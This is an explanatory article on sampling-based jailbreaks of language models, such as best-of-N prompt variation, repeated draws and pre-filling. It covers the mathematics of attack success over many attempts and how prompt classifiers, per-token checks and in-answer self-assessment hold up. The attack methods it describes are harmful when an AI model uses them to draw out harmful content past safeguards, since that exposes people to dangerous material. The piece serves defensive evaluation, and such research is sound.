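# Per-token harmfulness checks as a defence against sampling-based jailbreaks

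## What are sampling-based jailbreaks, and what is a per-token check?

A sampling-based jailbreak is an attack on a large language model in which someone asks for forbidden content many times and keeps the one response that provides it. The attack works because these models generate text partly at random, so the same request can bring nine refusals and then an answer. A per-token check is a defence that computes a harmfulness score for each token as the model generates a response, so that the company running the model can stop the response partway. Other safeguards check either the user's request before the model responds or the response once it is complete.

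### Decoding and temperature

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model takes the user's prompt and the text generated so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end. Researchers call this process decoding, and each response it produces is a draw.

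Write q for the prompt and Y for a response made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(Y | q) = P(y₁ | q) × P(y₂ | q, y₁) × … = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Early tokens strongly affect this product because every later factor depends on them. If a response to a harmful request happens to open with "Sure" instead of "Sorry", the model becomes much less likely to refuse later in the response.

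Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The model gives each token i a raw score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities in proportion to exp(zᵢ/τ), where τ is the temperature. Suppose only two opening tokens are possible, and at temperature 1 the one that begins a refusal has a probability of 90% and the one that begins a compliant answer has 10%. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 99% and 1%, and at temperature 2 they become 75% and 25%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

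Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much refusals depend on this kind of luck. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts on four openly available models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices). An AI judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Across the 20 runs, 18–28% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. Changing only the seed changed the label for 5–12% of prompts at temperature 0 and 12–24% at temperature 1. Some variation at temperature 0 is expected because rounding on graphics processors is not perfectly repeatable and the judge was not perfectly consistent.

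Many of the changes behind these figures involved partial answers, and the instability was concentrated in topics where the line between harmful and harmless is blurry. By Larsen's criterion, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. The figures therefore do not mean that a quarter of dangerous requests will be answered on a second try. More randomness did not always increase compliance either, as the rate of full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1, possibly because the text there was less coherent.

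### Refusal training and jailbreaks

Developers use refusal training to teach a model to answer prompts that look safe and decline those that don't. In terms of the formula above, this training moves probability from harmful responses to refusals, but rarely all of it.

Refusal training also depends heavily on how a request is worded. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave the company's o3 model two prompts that asked for the same technical information, one worded neutrally and the other hinting at bad intent. The model fully answered the neutral prompt and refused the other. OpenAI therefore changed the training reward for GPT-5. Each training response receives a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, so a clearly unsafe response earns no reward however helpful it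 is. This shifts the emphasis from the prompt to the output, but only during training. The deployed model still samples its responses at random, and some may be harmful.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, defines a jailbreak as a prompting strategy that aims to get around a model's safeguards and extract harmful information. Many jailbreaks disguise the request, for example by putting it in an elaborate fiction or a code, but sampling-based jailbreaks rely mainly on repeated attempts. An ordinary user will rarely see a harmful response that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of appearing, but an attacker who can ask several hundred times will probably get it. The attacker may repeat the same prompt or, in the variant known as best-of-N, change it at random on each attempt.

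### Three places to check

Besides training the model, a provider can add separate checks on the prompt, on the finished response, or on each token during decoding. Suppose a user asks for a short story in which a swindler telephones a pensioner and talks him out of his savings. Such scenes are common in crime fiction, and most of the model's samples are ordinary examples. Occasionally, though, the story turns after a paragraph into a complete script for a fraudulent call, ready to use on a real victim.

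A prompt check scores only the request, so the score is the same whether the model then produces a story or a script. The provider must therefore either allow the request every time or block it every time, even for novelists. There is no settled view on which is better. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of safety classifiers built on Alibaba's Qwen models, found that public test sets differ more in how they label prompts than in how they label responses. It attributes this to some test sets following a "trust-but-verify" approach, which lets borderline prompts through in the expectation of a safe answer, while others "prevent at source", even though some of the blocked prompts would have led to nothing bad.

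A check on the finished response can tell the story from the script because it covers the whole text. But most chat services stream their responses, displaying the text as the model produces it, so the user may have read the entire script before the check is done. The provider can avoid this by holding back every response until it has been checked, though this makes all users wait. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *SentGuard* that the provider wastes computing power generating text that it should have stopped much earlier.

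A per-token check computes a new score after every token. In the swindler example, the score might stay near 0.02 during the opening paragraph, climb to 0.3 as the dialogue starts to read like a template, and pass 0.5 at the 180th token, where the provider stops the response. If a draw remains a story, the provider lets it finish. The same prompt can therefore lead to different decisions depending on what the model produces, which makes the approach attractive against an attacker who relies on repeated draws.

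A per-token score normally covers the prompt and all the text up to that token, not just the token itself. Incomplete text is still harder to judge than complete text. The swindler's first sentence on the telephone, for example, could belong to the story or to the script. Yu and colleagues distinguish checks by when they run. For a response of T tokens, a finished-response check runs once, at token T, and a token-level check runs T times, once after each token. They argue that checking every token produces unstable verdicts and frequent false alarms, and propose checking at the end of each sentence instead. However, judging partial text may reduce accuracy only modestly. The Qwen3Guard classifiers that score each token were only about two points less accurate, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that judge the complete response.

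According to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), most guardrails in use as of April 2026 still judged a complete prompt or a complete response. But checks during decoding have reached major products. Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, in a page titled *Handle streaming refusals*, lists three ways a request can fail. The service may reject the input with an error code, the model may write a refusal itself, or a streaming classifier (a separate model that scores the response as it is generated) may halt the response midway. A single classifier can also check both the prompt and the response. Cunningham and colleagues describe one that first assesses the prompt alone, then scores the response in small batches of tokens, with the prompt still part of its input.

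### What the provider and the attacker control

Whether a per-token check is useful depends on who runs the model. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, a statement of what each side can see and do. *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025) gives one that suits per-token checks in general. The provider runs the model on its own machines, can see the probabilities at every step, and can withhold text before it reaches the user. The attacker sends prompts through a website or programming interface and reads the replies. The paper's own check is a red flag token, a special vocabulary item that the model is trained to produce when its output is turning harmful.

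In a more permissive version of this threat model, the attacker can also pre-fill the response by writing its first few words, and the model continues from there. In the formula for P(Y | q), the attacker fixes y₁, y₂ and perhaps a dozen more tokens, and the model samples the rest. Because refusals usually come at the start of a response, a compliant-sounding opening can get the model past the point where it would have refused. Prompt checks that run only on the user's message offer no protection against this. A per-token check can score both the attacker's opening words and the continuation, and Xhonneux and colleagues gave their check access to both.

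Some providers have since removed these options. Anthropic documents pre-filling as a way for developers to constrain part of a response, but states that its Claude Fable 5.2 model returns an error when a developer tries it. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature other than the default, and according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, that model only permits a temperature of 1.0. These restrictions prevent an attacker from controlling the opening words or the degree of randomness, but sampling at temperature 1 is still random, so an attacker who sends the same prompt repeatedly will still receive different responses.

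A per-token check can't stop an attacker who holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run the decoding on their own computer. The check may still compute a high score at the 180th token, but the attacker can ignore the score or delete the code that produces it, and read the text either way. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore exclude this setting from their claims. A per-token check is a safeguard for hosted services, where the provider runs the model and controls what reaches the user.

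In an intermediate case, a provider lets customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. An attacker can then weaken the model's refusals without having the weights. The provider still controls what leaves its servers, so a flag is still useful as long as the check still works after the extra training.

### Thresholds and error rates

Providers usually turn a check's score into a decision by setting a threshold, such as 0.5, and flagging any response that scores at or above it. The miss rate is the share of harmful responses that the check fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. For example, in a test with 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless responses, a check with a threshold of 0.5 might miss 20 of the harmful ones (10%) and flag 30 of the harmless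 ones (3%). With a threshold of 0.2, it might miss only 6 harmful responses (3%) but flag 120 harmless ones (12%).

A per-token check's error rate depends heavily on whether one counts errors by token or by response. In a 500-token response, the check has 500 chances to raise a false alarm. If each token had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of being wrongly flagged, about 5% of harmless responses of that length would trigger a false alarm. In practice, the scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the real figure would be lower. Because small per-token error rates can still add up over a response, Yu and colleagues count a safe response as a false alarm if their check flags it at any point.

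Threshold values can't be compared across different checks. Xhonneux and colleagues flagged a response when the probability of the red flag token passed 0.001 on two of their models and 0.01 on a third. Those thresholds would make little sense for a classifier whose scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. For their early comparison of systems, Cunningham and colleagues instead chose thresholds at which the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chats. Their classifiers target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are presumably rare in such chats, so this refusal rate should be close to a false alarm rate.

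To measure attacks, researchers need a common list of things a model should not do. They usually use *HarmBench* (2024), by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, which contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that also involve an image. The behaviours fall into seven categories, including cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological weapons.

The basic measure of an attack is its attack success rate, which Mazeika and colleagues define as the percentage of test prompts that elicit the harmful behaviour. They assume greedy decoding, so each prompt has exactly one response. Measuring success this way takes little compute and makes results easy to compare, but it can miss harmful responses that appear in only some samples. A prompt that yields a harmful response in one sample out of fifty will most likely count as a failure for the attacker.

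The attack success rate at N is the more informative measure for sampling-based jailbreaks. It is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts gets a harmful response. If 3 requests out of 100 succeed on the first attempt and another 40 succeed within the next 99, the rate is 3% at N = 1 and 43% at N = 100. When a check is in place, an attempt succeeds only if the model produces a harmful response and the check misses it. The relevant miss rate is therefore the one on the rare harmful responses that repeated attempts produce, which may differ from the miss rate on a standard test set.

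## How does an attacker's success grow with the number of attempts?

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering one particular harmful request each time someone tries it. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, N of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

P(success within N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, and the chance of at least one success rises to about 60% over 90 attempts. The attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, or 100 here, but the number varies widely, with a 50% chance of success within 69 attempts and a 95% chance within 298. When p is small, the chance of success over N attempts depends almost entirely on the product of N and p. If better refusal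 training cuts p from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker can cancel the improvement by trying ten times as often.

The formula also covers an attacker who changes the prompt at random on each attempt. In that case, p is the average chance of success over all the variations the attacker might use. The formula does not cover an attacker who rewrites the prompt in response to each refusal, because p then changes during the attack.

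The attempts also have to differ from one another. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that some of their hundred-draw sets amounted to one attempt repeated a hundred times, because they had sent a fixed prompt to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. They raised the temperature to 1, reran the whole experiment, and now recommend routinely counting the distinct responses among the draws.

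When a model samples with substantial randomness, an attacker can succeed just by repeating a request. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an open model from 2023. None succeeded when sent once, but when the researchers sent each request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, an AI evaluator found at least one harmful response for half of them.

### When some requests are harder than others

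In a benchmark such as HarmBench, p differs between requests, partly because of the requests themselves. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) ranked requests by how many attempts each one took and found similar rankings across most models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

The attack success rate at N is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over all requests, so it depends on how p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies between requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and the mean is a/(a + b). When a is below 1, the density is highest near zero, so many requests almost never succeed.

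This choice makes the average easy to calculate. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N × p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b) dp = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises the exponent of (1 − p), so the integral is another beta function with N added to b. The attack success rate at N is therefore

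ASR at N = 1 − B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

For large N, the unbroken share approximately follows a power law, proportional to N^(−a). N attempts will almost certainly break any request whose p is well above 1/N and will probably not break one whose p is well below it, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. Near zero, the Beta density is roughly proportional to p^(a−1), so the area under it up to 1/N is roughly proportional to (1/N)^a.

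When a = 0.5 and b = 20, the average p is about 2.4%. The table compares this case with one in which every request has that average p.

| Attempts per request | Success if p varies as Beta(0.5, 20) | Success if every p is 2.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 19% | 22% |
| 100 | 59% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 86% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | almost 100% |

The two cases look identical in a test with one attempt per request, but after 100 attempts the share of requests still unbroken is 41% in one and 8% in the other. They differ because the attacker breaks the easy requests first, so the remaining ones are harder. Among requests that have survived N attempts, the chance p that an attempt succeeds follows a Beta distribution with parameters a and b + N, so its average is a/(a + b + N). In this example, a request that has survived 100 attempts has only a 0.4% chance of being broken by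 the next one. The attacker keeps gaining, but each further gain takes more attempts. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 cuts the unbroken share by a factor of about nine.

Measured success rates also grow more slowly than they would if every attempt had the same chance of success. Zhang and colleagues ran best-of-N against Google's open model Gemma-2-9B. About 4.3% of individual draws succeeded, which would imply 99% success at N = 100 if all requests were equally hard, but the actual figure was 62%. Tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, show a similar gap. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan measured success rates against that model of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, where equal chances would have given about 99%.

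The Beta model assumes that every request has some chance of success, so it predicts that an attacker with enough attempts will eventually succeed on every request. If the language model would never answer some requests, the true success rate levels off below 100% and the Beta model overstates the risk at large N.

### The best-of-N experiments

Hughes and colleagues introduced best-of-N jailbreaking in December 2024. They took 159 requests from HarmBench and made up to 10,000 attempts at each. For each attempt, they made random surface changes to the text and sampled one response at temperature 1. An AI grader assessed the responses, and the researchers reviewed the ones it flagged by hand. They counted a response as a success if it contained information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete.

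The attack eventually succeeded on 78% of the requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% with GPT-4o. Sending each request to Sonnet once in its plain form succeeded for one of the 159 requests (0.6%). Much of the increase came early, with success on Sonnet reaching 41% at N = 100. On GPT-4o, a run with N = 100 succeeded on half of the requests and cost $9 in total.

Those models are now well out of date, and the experiment did not always include every safeguard a provider offered. Google's Gemini API had an optional safety filter, which the researchers switched off because an attacker would do the same. The 50% figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro therefore reflects only the model's own refusals, not the best protection available at the time.

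For many of the models, the results lay close to a simple curve:

−log(ASR) = c × N^(−d)

The constants c and d (a and b in the original paper) differ between models. For Sonnet, the success rates of 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000 correspond to a d of about 0.28, and a curve through those two points would give about 62% at 1,000. When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR) almost equals the share of requests still unbroken, so the curve approaches the power law that the Beta model predicts. Feng and colleagues pointed out this connection. It means that d corresponds to the Beta parameter a, and so reflects how many very resistant requests there are.

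Hughes and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. But the forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended with high success rates.

Varying the prompt raised success more than repeating it did. With 500 attempts per request at temperature 1, varied prompts had 3.5 to 22 times the success rate of a single plain prompt sent repeatedly, across the three leading models compared. Varied prompts also worked without much randomness from the model. When the researchers repeated the 10,000-attempt experiment at temperature 0, success fell by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Forcing a model to use greedy decoding would therefore still leave it exposed to best-of-N, because each new wording gives the attacker another chance.

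A prompt that had worked once usually failed when the researchers tried it again. They sampled each successful text prompt another 100 times at temperature 1, and on average about 30% of the new responses were harmful, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates are far higher than for a typical variation, so the successful prompts were better than most, but their original success also depended on chance. The researchers found no significant patterns that distinguished successful variations from the rest.

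### Better prompts or more draws

Best-of-N does not refine its prompts. Many other jailbreaks revise one prompt over hundreds of steps, then test the final version with a single greedy response. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) treat revising prompts and sampling more responses as two ways to use a fixed amount of computing power. They ran five published prompt-revising attacks on four open models of up to 8 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. They kept every intermediate prompt and sampled many responses to each, so they could later calculate how well any division of the computing power would have worked.

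One revision step used as much computation as generating between 35 and 392 responses, depending on the attack. An attacker who stopped revising earlier and generated 100 to 200 responses could therefore cause the same level of harm with up to 100 times less computation than the usual approach. For the same total computation, generating more responses raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points.

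For most of the attacks, prompts from late in the revision process were hardly more effective than the first one. The strongest attack did improve its prompts, but mainly by making refusals less common. When the model did not refuse, its answers to later prompts were no more likely to be seriously harmful than its answers to earlier ones. Some of the apparent progress of these methods may therefore come from making more attempts.

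Drawing more samples only partly makes up for a weaker prompt. Beyer and colleagues jailbroke Llama 3.1 8B on 46% of plain requests with 50 draws each, and on 65% with 1,000. If all the requests had been equally hard, 1,000 draws would have succeeded on almost all of them.

These results make a success rate hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Under one attack in the same study, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one response per prompt but less safe with 50, because it produced harmful responses rarely but on more of the requests. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewords a request with one that wraps it in fiction. The rewording attack led by 32 points when it could generate up to 25 responses and the fiction attack only one. When they limited both to five, the rewording attack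 trailed by 50 points, but they had also changed how its search worked, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

### Estimating the risk at large N

A provider may want to know the risk from 10,000 attempts without paying for 10,000 attempts at every request. When it already has enough draws, no model of p is necessary. If k of n stored draws for a request were harmful, the chance that a random selection of N of them includes at least one harmful response is exactly

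1 − C(n − k, N) / C(n, N)

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from n. With 4 harmful responses among 100 draws, the chance for N = 10 is about 35%. Zhang and colleagues average this quantity over all requests to obtain their success rates. The calculation stops at N = n, however, so it can't predict what would happen with more attempts than the tester has made.

Estimating p for each request as k/n and putting it into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N badly underestimates the risk, because the estimate is zero for every request with no successes so far. A request with a p of 0.3% has a 74% chance of yielding no harmful response in 100 attempts, but a 95% chance of yielding at least one in 1,000.

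Feng and colleagues instead fit a single Beta distribution to the counts from all the requests together, taking into account that each count is itself partly luck. They then start from the success rate they have measured at n attempts and extend it with the power law:

ASR at N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^a

In the example with a = 0.5, success at 100 attempts is 59%, which leaves 41% unbroken. The formula predicts that ten times as many attempts will multiply that 41% by the square root of one tenth, reducing it to 13%, so success at 1,000 attempts should be 87%. The exact value is 86%.

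They tested the Beta method on the 159 HarmBench requests, using every combination of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automatic judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the request-by-request estimate. For random surface changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate was 92.6% according to one judge. The Beta method predicted 89.4%, and the request-by-request estimate was 77.2%.

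The same fit can be used to estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a given success rate. In one case the method predicted that 95% success would take about 466 attempts, and it took 484. A provider could use such estimates to compare models by the effort needed to break them. But the fitted values apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so a new attack requires a new fit.

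### The dispute over the power law

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is not the true shape of the curve. The paper, from September 2026, also separates two quantities that best-of-N normally combines: the number of prompt variations, N, and the number of responses drawn from each variation, M. For one request, the chance of success is

1 − [average of (1 − p)^M over the variations]^N

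The distinction matters because some variations work much better than others. Suppose one variation in ten has a p of 20% and the rest never work. An attacker who draws one response from each of 20 random variations succeeds 33% of the time. An attacker who draws all 20 responses from a single random variation succeeds only 10% of the time, because nine times out of ten that variation never works. The difference is smaller when good variations are more common or have a lower p. Extra draws from the same prompt then help nearly as much as new prompts until M becomes large.

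Biroli describes how p varies using a trap model, which physicists developed to explain how particles in glassy materials escape from energy wells. Here the well corresponds to safe responses, and a harmful response is an escape over a barrier. Each request has a fixed barrier α, and each random variation of the prompt adds a further barrier η. The probability that one draw is harmful is

p = exp(−α − η/T)

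with a maximum of 1, where T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the second barrier easier to cross but leaves the first unchanged. Five numbers describe a whole model: the average and spread of α, the average and spread of the sensitivity to prompt variations, and the correlation between the two properties.

In this model, the average p for different requests roughly follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution, so the unbroken share eventually falls faster than any fixed power of N. In an experiment on an open model, Biroli found that the exponent rose from about 0.1 at N = 2 to more than 2 somewhere between N = 100 and N = 1,000. Doubling the attempts reduces the unbroken share by 7% when the exponent is 0.1 and by 75% when it is 2. A power law fitted to a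 small number of attempts would then underestimate a persistent attacker's success, which may be why the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were too low for the models that broke most often.

To compare the two theories, Biroli fitted both to results from up to 100 variations of each of 400 requests, then predicted the share of requests that would remain unbroken after up to 10,000 variations. On two Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the trap model's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta model's were off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. The result held with a second, stricter judge. On the smaller Qwen model, however, the theories agreed until fewer than one request in a thousand remained unbroken, so the choice between them made almost no difference to the predicted success rate.

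The experiments covered only open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments also added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a customer of a hosted service can't do. Biroli found the same structure with ordinary changes to the text, but the fitted numbers may not carry over to the largest commercial models.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) offer a different account in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*. They prove that the shape of the curve depends on the most resistant requests. If some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero, the unbroken share falls as a power of the number of attempts, as in the Beta model. If every request has a p above some positive minimum, the share eventually falls exponentially, which is much faster. They argue that a strong attack can move a model from the first case to the second.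 In their experiments, Llama-3.2-3B showed the faster decline when they added an optimised attack text to the prompts, while a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to the power law.

Biroli accepts that measurements show an exponential decline but attributes it to the limited number of test requests. With 400 requests, an attacker eventually breaks all but the hardest one, and the curve then follows that request's (1 − p)^N, which is exponential. Biroli recalculated the curve for random subsets of the requests and found that the exponential part began later for larger subsets. This is good evidence that the explanation holds for the paper's data, but it doesn't rule out a real minimum value of p under stronger attacks. A stronger attack would also raise p for the hardest request, so both explanations predict an earlier exponential decline on a fixed set of requests.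 Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by running a strong attack on much larger sets.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* proposes a third curve, a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then flattens towards a ceiling. It relates success to the attacker's computing resources across four kinds of attack. The choice of curve matters most when a provider extrapolates, because all of these curves can fit the first hundred attempts reasonably well and still differ at the ten-thousandth. A direct measurement at the number of attempts a real attacker could make is therefore more useful than any of them.

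### Results on models from 2026

Tests on newer models show much larger differences between providers. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on four leading models in July 2026. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

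The same formula applies here if each random combination counts as one attempt. On Grok 4.5, the success rate was 6.3%, so an attacker would need to try about 16 combinations on average to find one that works. For the two models with no successes, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of 1,000 failures in a row. FAR.AI therefore reports a minimum cost for breaking these models and does not call them secure. Choosing better combinations also helped far more than trying more random ones would have. Of 500 combinations that experts assembled by hand, 385 were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 231 were on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were on the other two models.

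Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. Six fixed disguises for each request succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. These results suggest that superficial changes to a prompt are much less effective than they were in 2024, but six fixed disguises reveal little about how well a best-of-N attack with thousands of random variations would work. An attack in which another AI model read the responses and revised its prompts succeeded on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8, 5.0% for Fable 5 and 8.8% for the newer Fable 5.1.

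On both Fable models, the first of three rounds of revision produced slightly more than half of those successes, and the third produced far fewer new ones. This is expected when requests differ in difficulty, because the easy ones succeed first. Franco tested the models through their API, without the filters and monitoring that a finished product may add, which would lower the success rates further.

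## Why does a check on the prompt weaken under repeated attempts?

A prompt check makes one decision about the user's input and does not examine the response the model then samples. The protection this gives depends on what changes between attempts. An attacker may repeat one prompt or vary it each time. In some defences, the model assesses the prompt as part of writing its answer, so the result of the check is also random.

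Suppose a classifier lets through a share g of the prompts that an attacker might use for some harmful request, and the model gives a harmful response to a prompt that gets through with probability p. If the attacker picks one prompt and repeats it, a classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same text will block every attempt or none. The chance of success within N attempts is then

g × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

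which never exceeds g. If the attacker sends a new random variation each time, the classifier has to make a new decision each time, and the chance becomes

1 − (1 − gp)^N

which approaches 100%. With g = 5% and p = 2%, both attackers have a 0.1% chance on the first attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the one who repeats a prompt has a 5% chance of having succeeded, and the one who varies it has a 63% chance.

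When the model judges the prompt within its own response, the second formula applies even to a single repeated prompt. Here g is the chance that the model judges the prompt harmless in any one draw.

Zhang and colleagues measured all three situations in *Depth, Not Breadth*, published in July 2026. They drew 100 responses for each of 100 HarmBench requests, at temperature 1, from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One of their attacks was ordinary best-of-N, with 100 different prompts per request. The other used a fixed disguise to express each request in a different format, so all 100 draws came from the same prompt. A request counted as lost if an AI judge found at least one of its 100 responses harmful.

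### One prompt, many draws

One of the defences normalised the text of each prompt and then screened it with WildGuard, an open safety classifier. WildGuard made its only decision about each prompt before the first draw, and repeating the prompt did not change the verdict. It let through 60 of the 100 disguised prompts and blocked the other 40. On Llama-3.1-8B, about 26% of single draws were harmful with this defence in place, but after 100 draws the attacker had succeeded on 58 of the 60 requests that got through.

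Blocked requests stayed blocked however often the attacker tried, because the check's verdict on a prompt is fixed. This advantage is smaller if the attacker can disguise the request differently. The check also lets some prompts through for good reason, such as a request for a crime story that only occasionally produces a script the attacker could use.

### Many prompts, one classifier

Varying the prompt weakened the same defence much more than repeating the disguise did. Zhang and colleagues divided the success rate with the classifier by the success rate without it, so a ratio of 1 means the classifier has no effect. For best-of-N on Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio rose from 0.56 with one varied prompt to 0.88 with 100, while for the repeated disguise it rose only from 0.53 to 0.61.

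Some of this increase is expected, because a defence that only lowers the chance of success per attempt will always look weaker as the number of attempts grows. Without a classifier, the attacker had already succeeded on 89 of the 100 requests by the hundredth draw and could gain at most 11 more, while the attacker facing the classifier had more requests left to succeed on.

WildGuard let through about 45% of the varied prompts, including at least one for 93 of the 100 requests. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, let through only 2.6%, but that still included at least one for 53 requests. Only 16 of those requests led to a harmful response, because the model often refused the few prompts that reached it. The ratio for Llama Guard 3 was therefore about 0.02 for a single draw and 0.18 after 100. A good classifier still gave substantial protection against 100 attempts, but much less than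 a test with one attempt per request would suggest.

Normalising the text did not undo the variation. The researchers standardised characters, capital letters and spacing, but all 100 versions of each request were still different. Normalisation also raised the success rate of single draws on the otherwise undefended model from 11% to 15%, probably because the model could understand the cleaned-up text more easily.

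The attacker's number of real chances depends on how the prompts differ as well as how many there are. Llama Guard 3 let through at least one version of 86 requests when the researchers reworded them, compared with 53 when they made surface changes. For WildGuard, rewording reduced the number from 93 to 67. Each classifier was more vulnerable to a different kind of change, so a provider that tests against only one kind may badly misjudge its defence.

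### When the verdict is part of the answer

SAGE, a published defence, adds an instruction to the user's prompt telling the model to assess whether the request is harmful before responding. The model writes its assessment and its answer in a single generation. This takes little compute and requires no second model, but the assessment is sampled text, so it can differ each time the prompt is run.

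On Gemma-2-9B, about 23 of 10,000 draws (0.2%) were harmful under SAGE, compared with about 444 (4.4%) under Llama Guard 3. However, over 100 draws of each disguised prompt, SAGE allowed at least one harmful response for 12 requests and Llama Guard 3 for 10. That difference is too small to show that either is better, but SAGE's much lower rate of harmful responses per draw clearly gave it no advantage against a persistent attacker. The request totals were similar because SAGE's failures were spread across a dozen requests, while Llama Guard 3's were concentrated on the few requests it had let through.

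To measure how much of this came from resampling the verdict, Zhang and colleagues repeated the disguised attack at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from the model's output. They compared SAGE with SelfDefend, which asks a separate model whether the prompt is harmful and always runs that model at temperature 0. The table shows how many of 100 requests each defence lost at temperature 1 and then at temperature 0.

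| Model | No defence | SAGE (verdict within the answer) | SelfDefend (separate model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

Without randomness, SAGE's losses fell by 73% on Llama-3.1-8B and by 94% or more on Gemma and Qwen, far more than the undefended models' losses did. SelfDefend's losses changed much less. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap between the two defences was too uncertain to show a clear difference.

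The researchers therefore advise providers to do the screening in a call separate from generation, one that gives the same verdict each time. Repeating a prompt can then get an attacker a new answer, but it won't change the verdict. The separate call doesn't necessarily need a different model. A third defence, in which the model checked its own output in a second call, also depended less on randomness than SAGE did.

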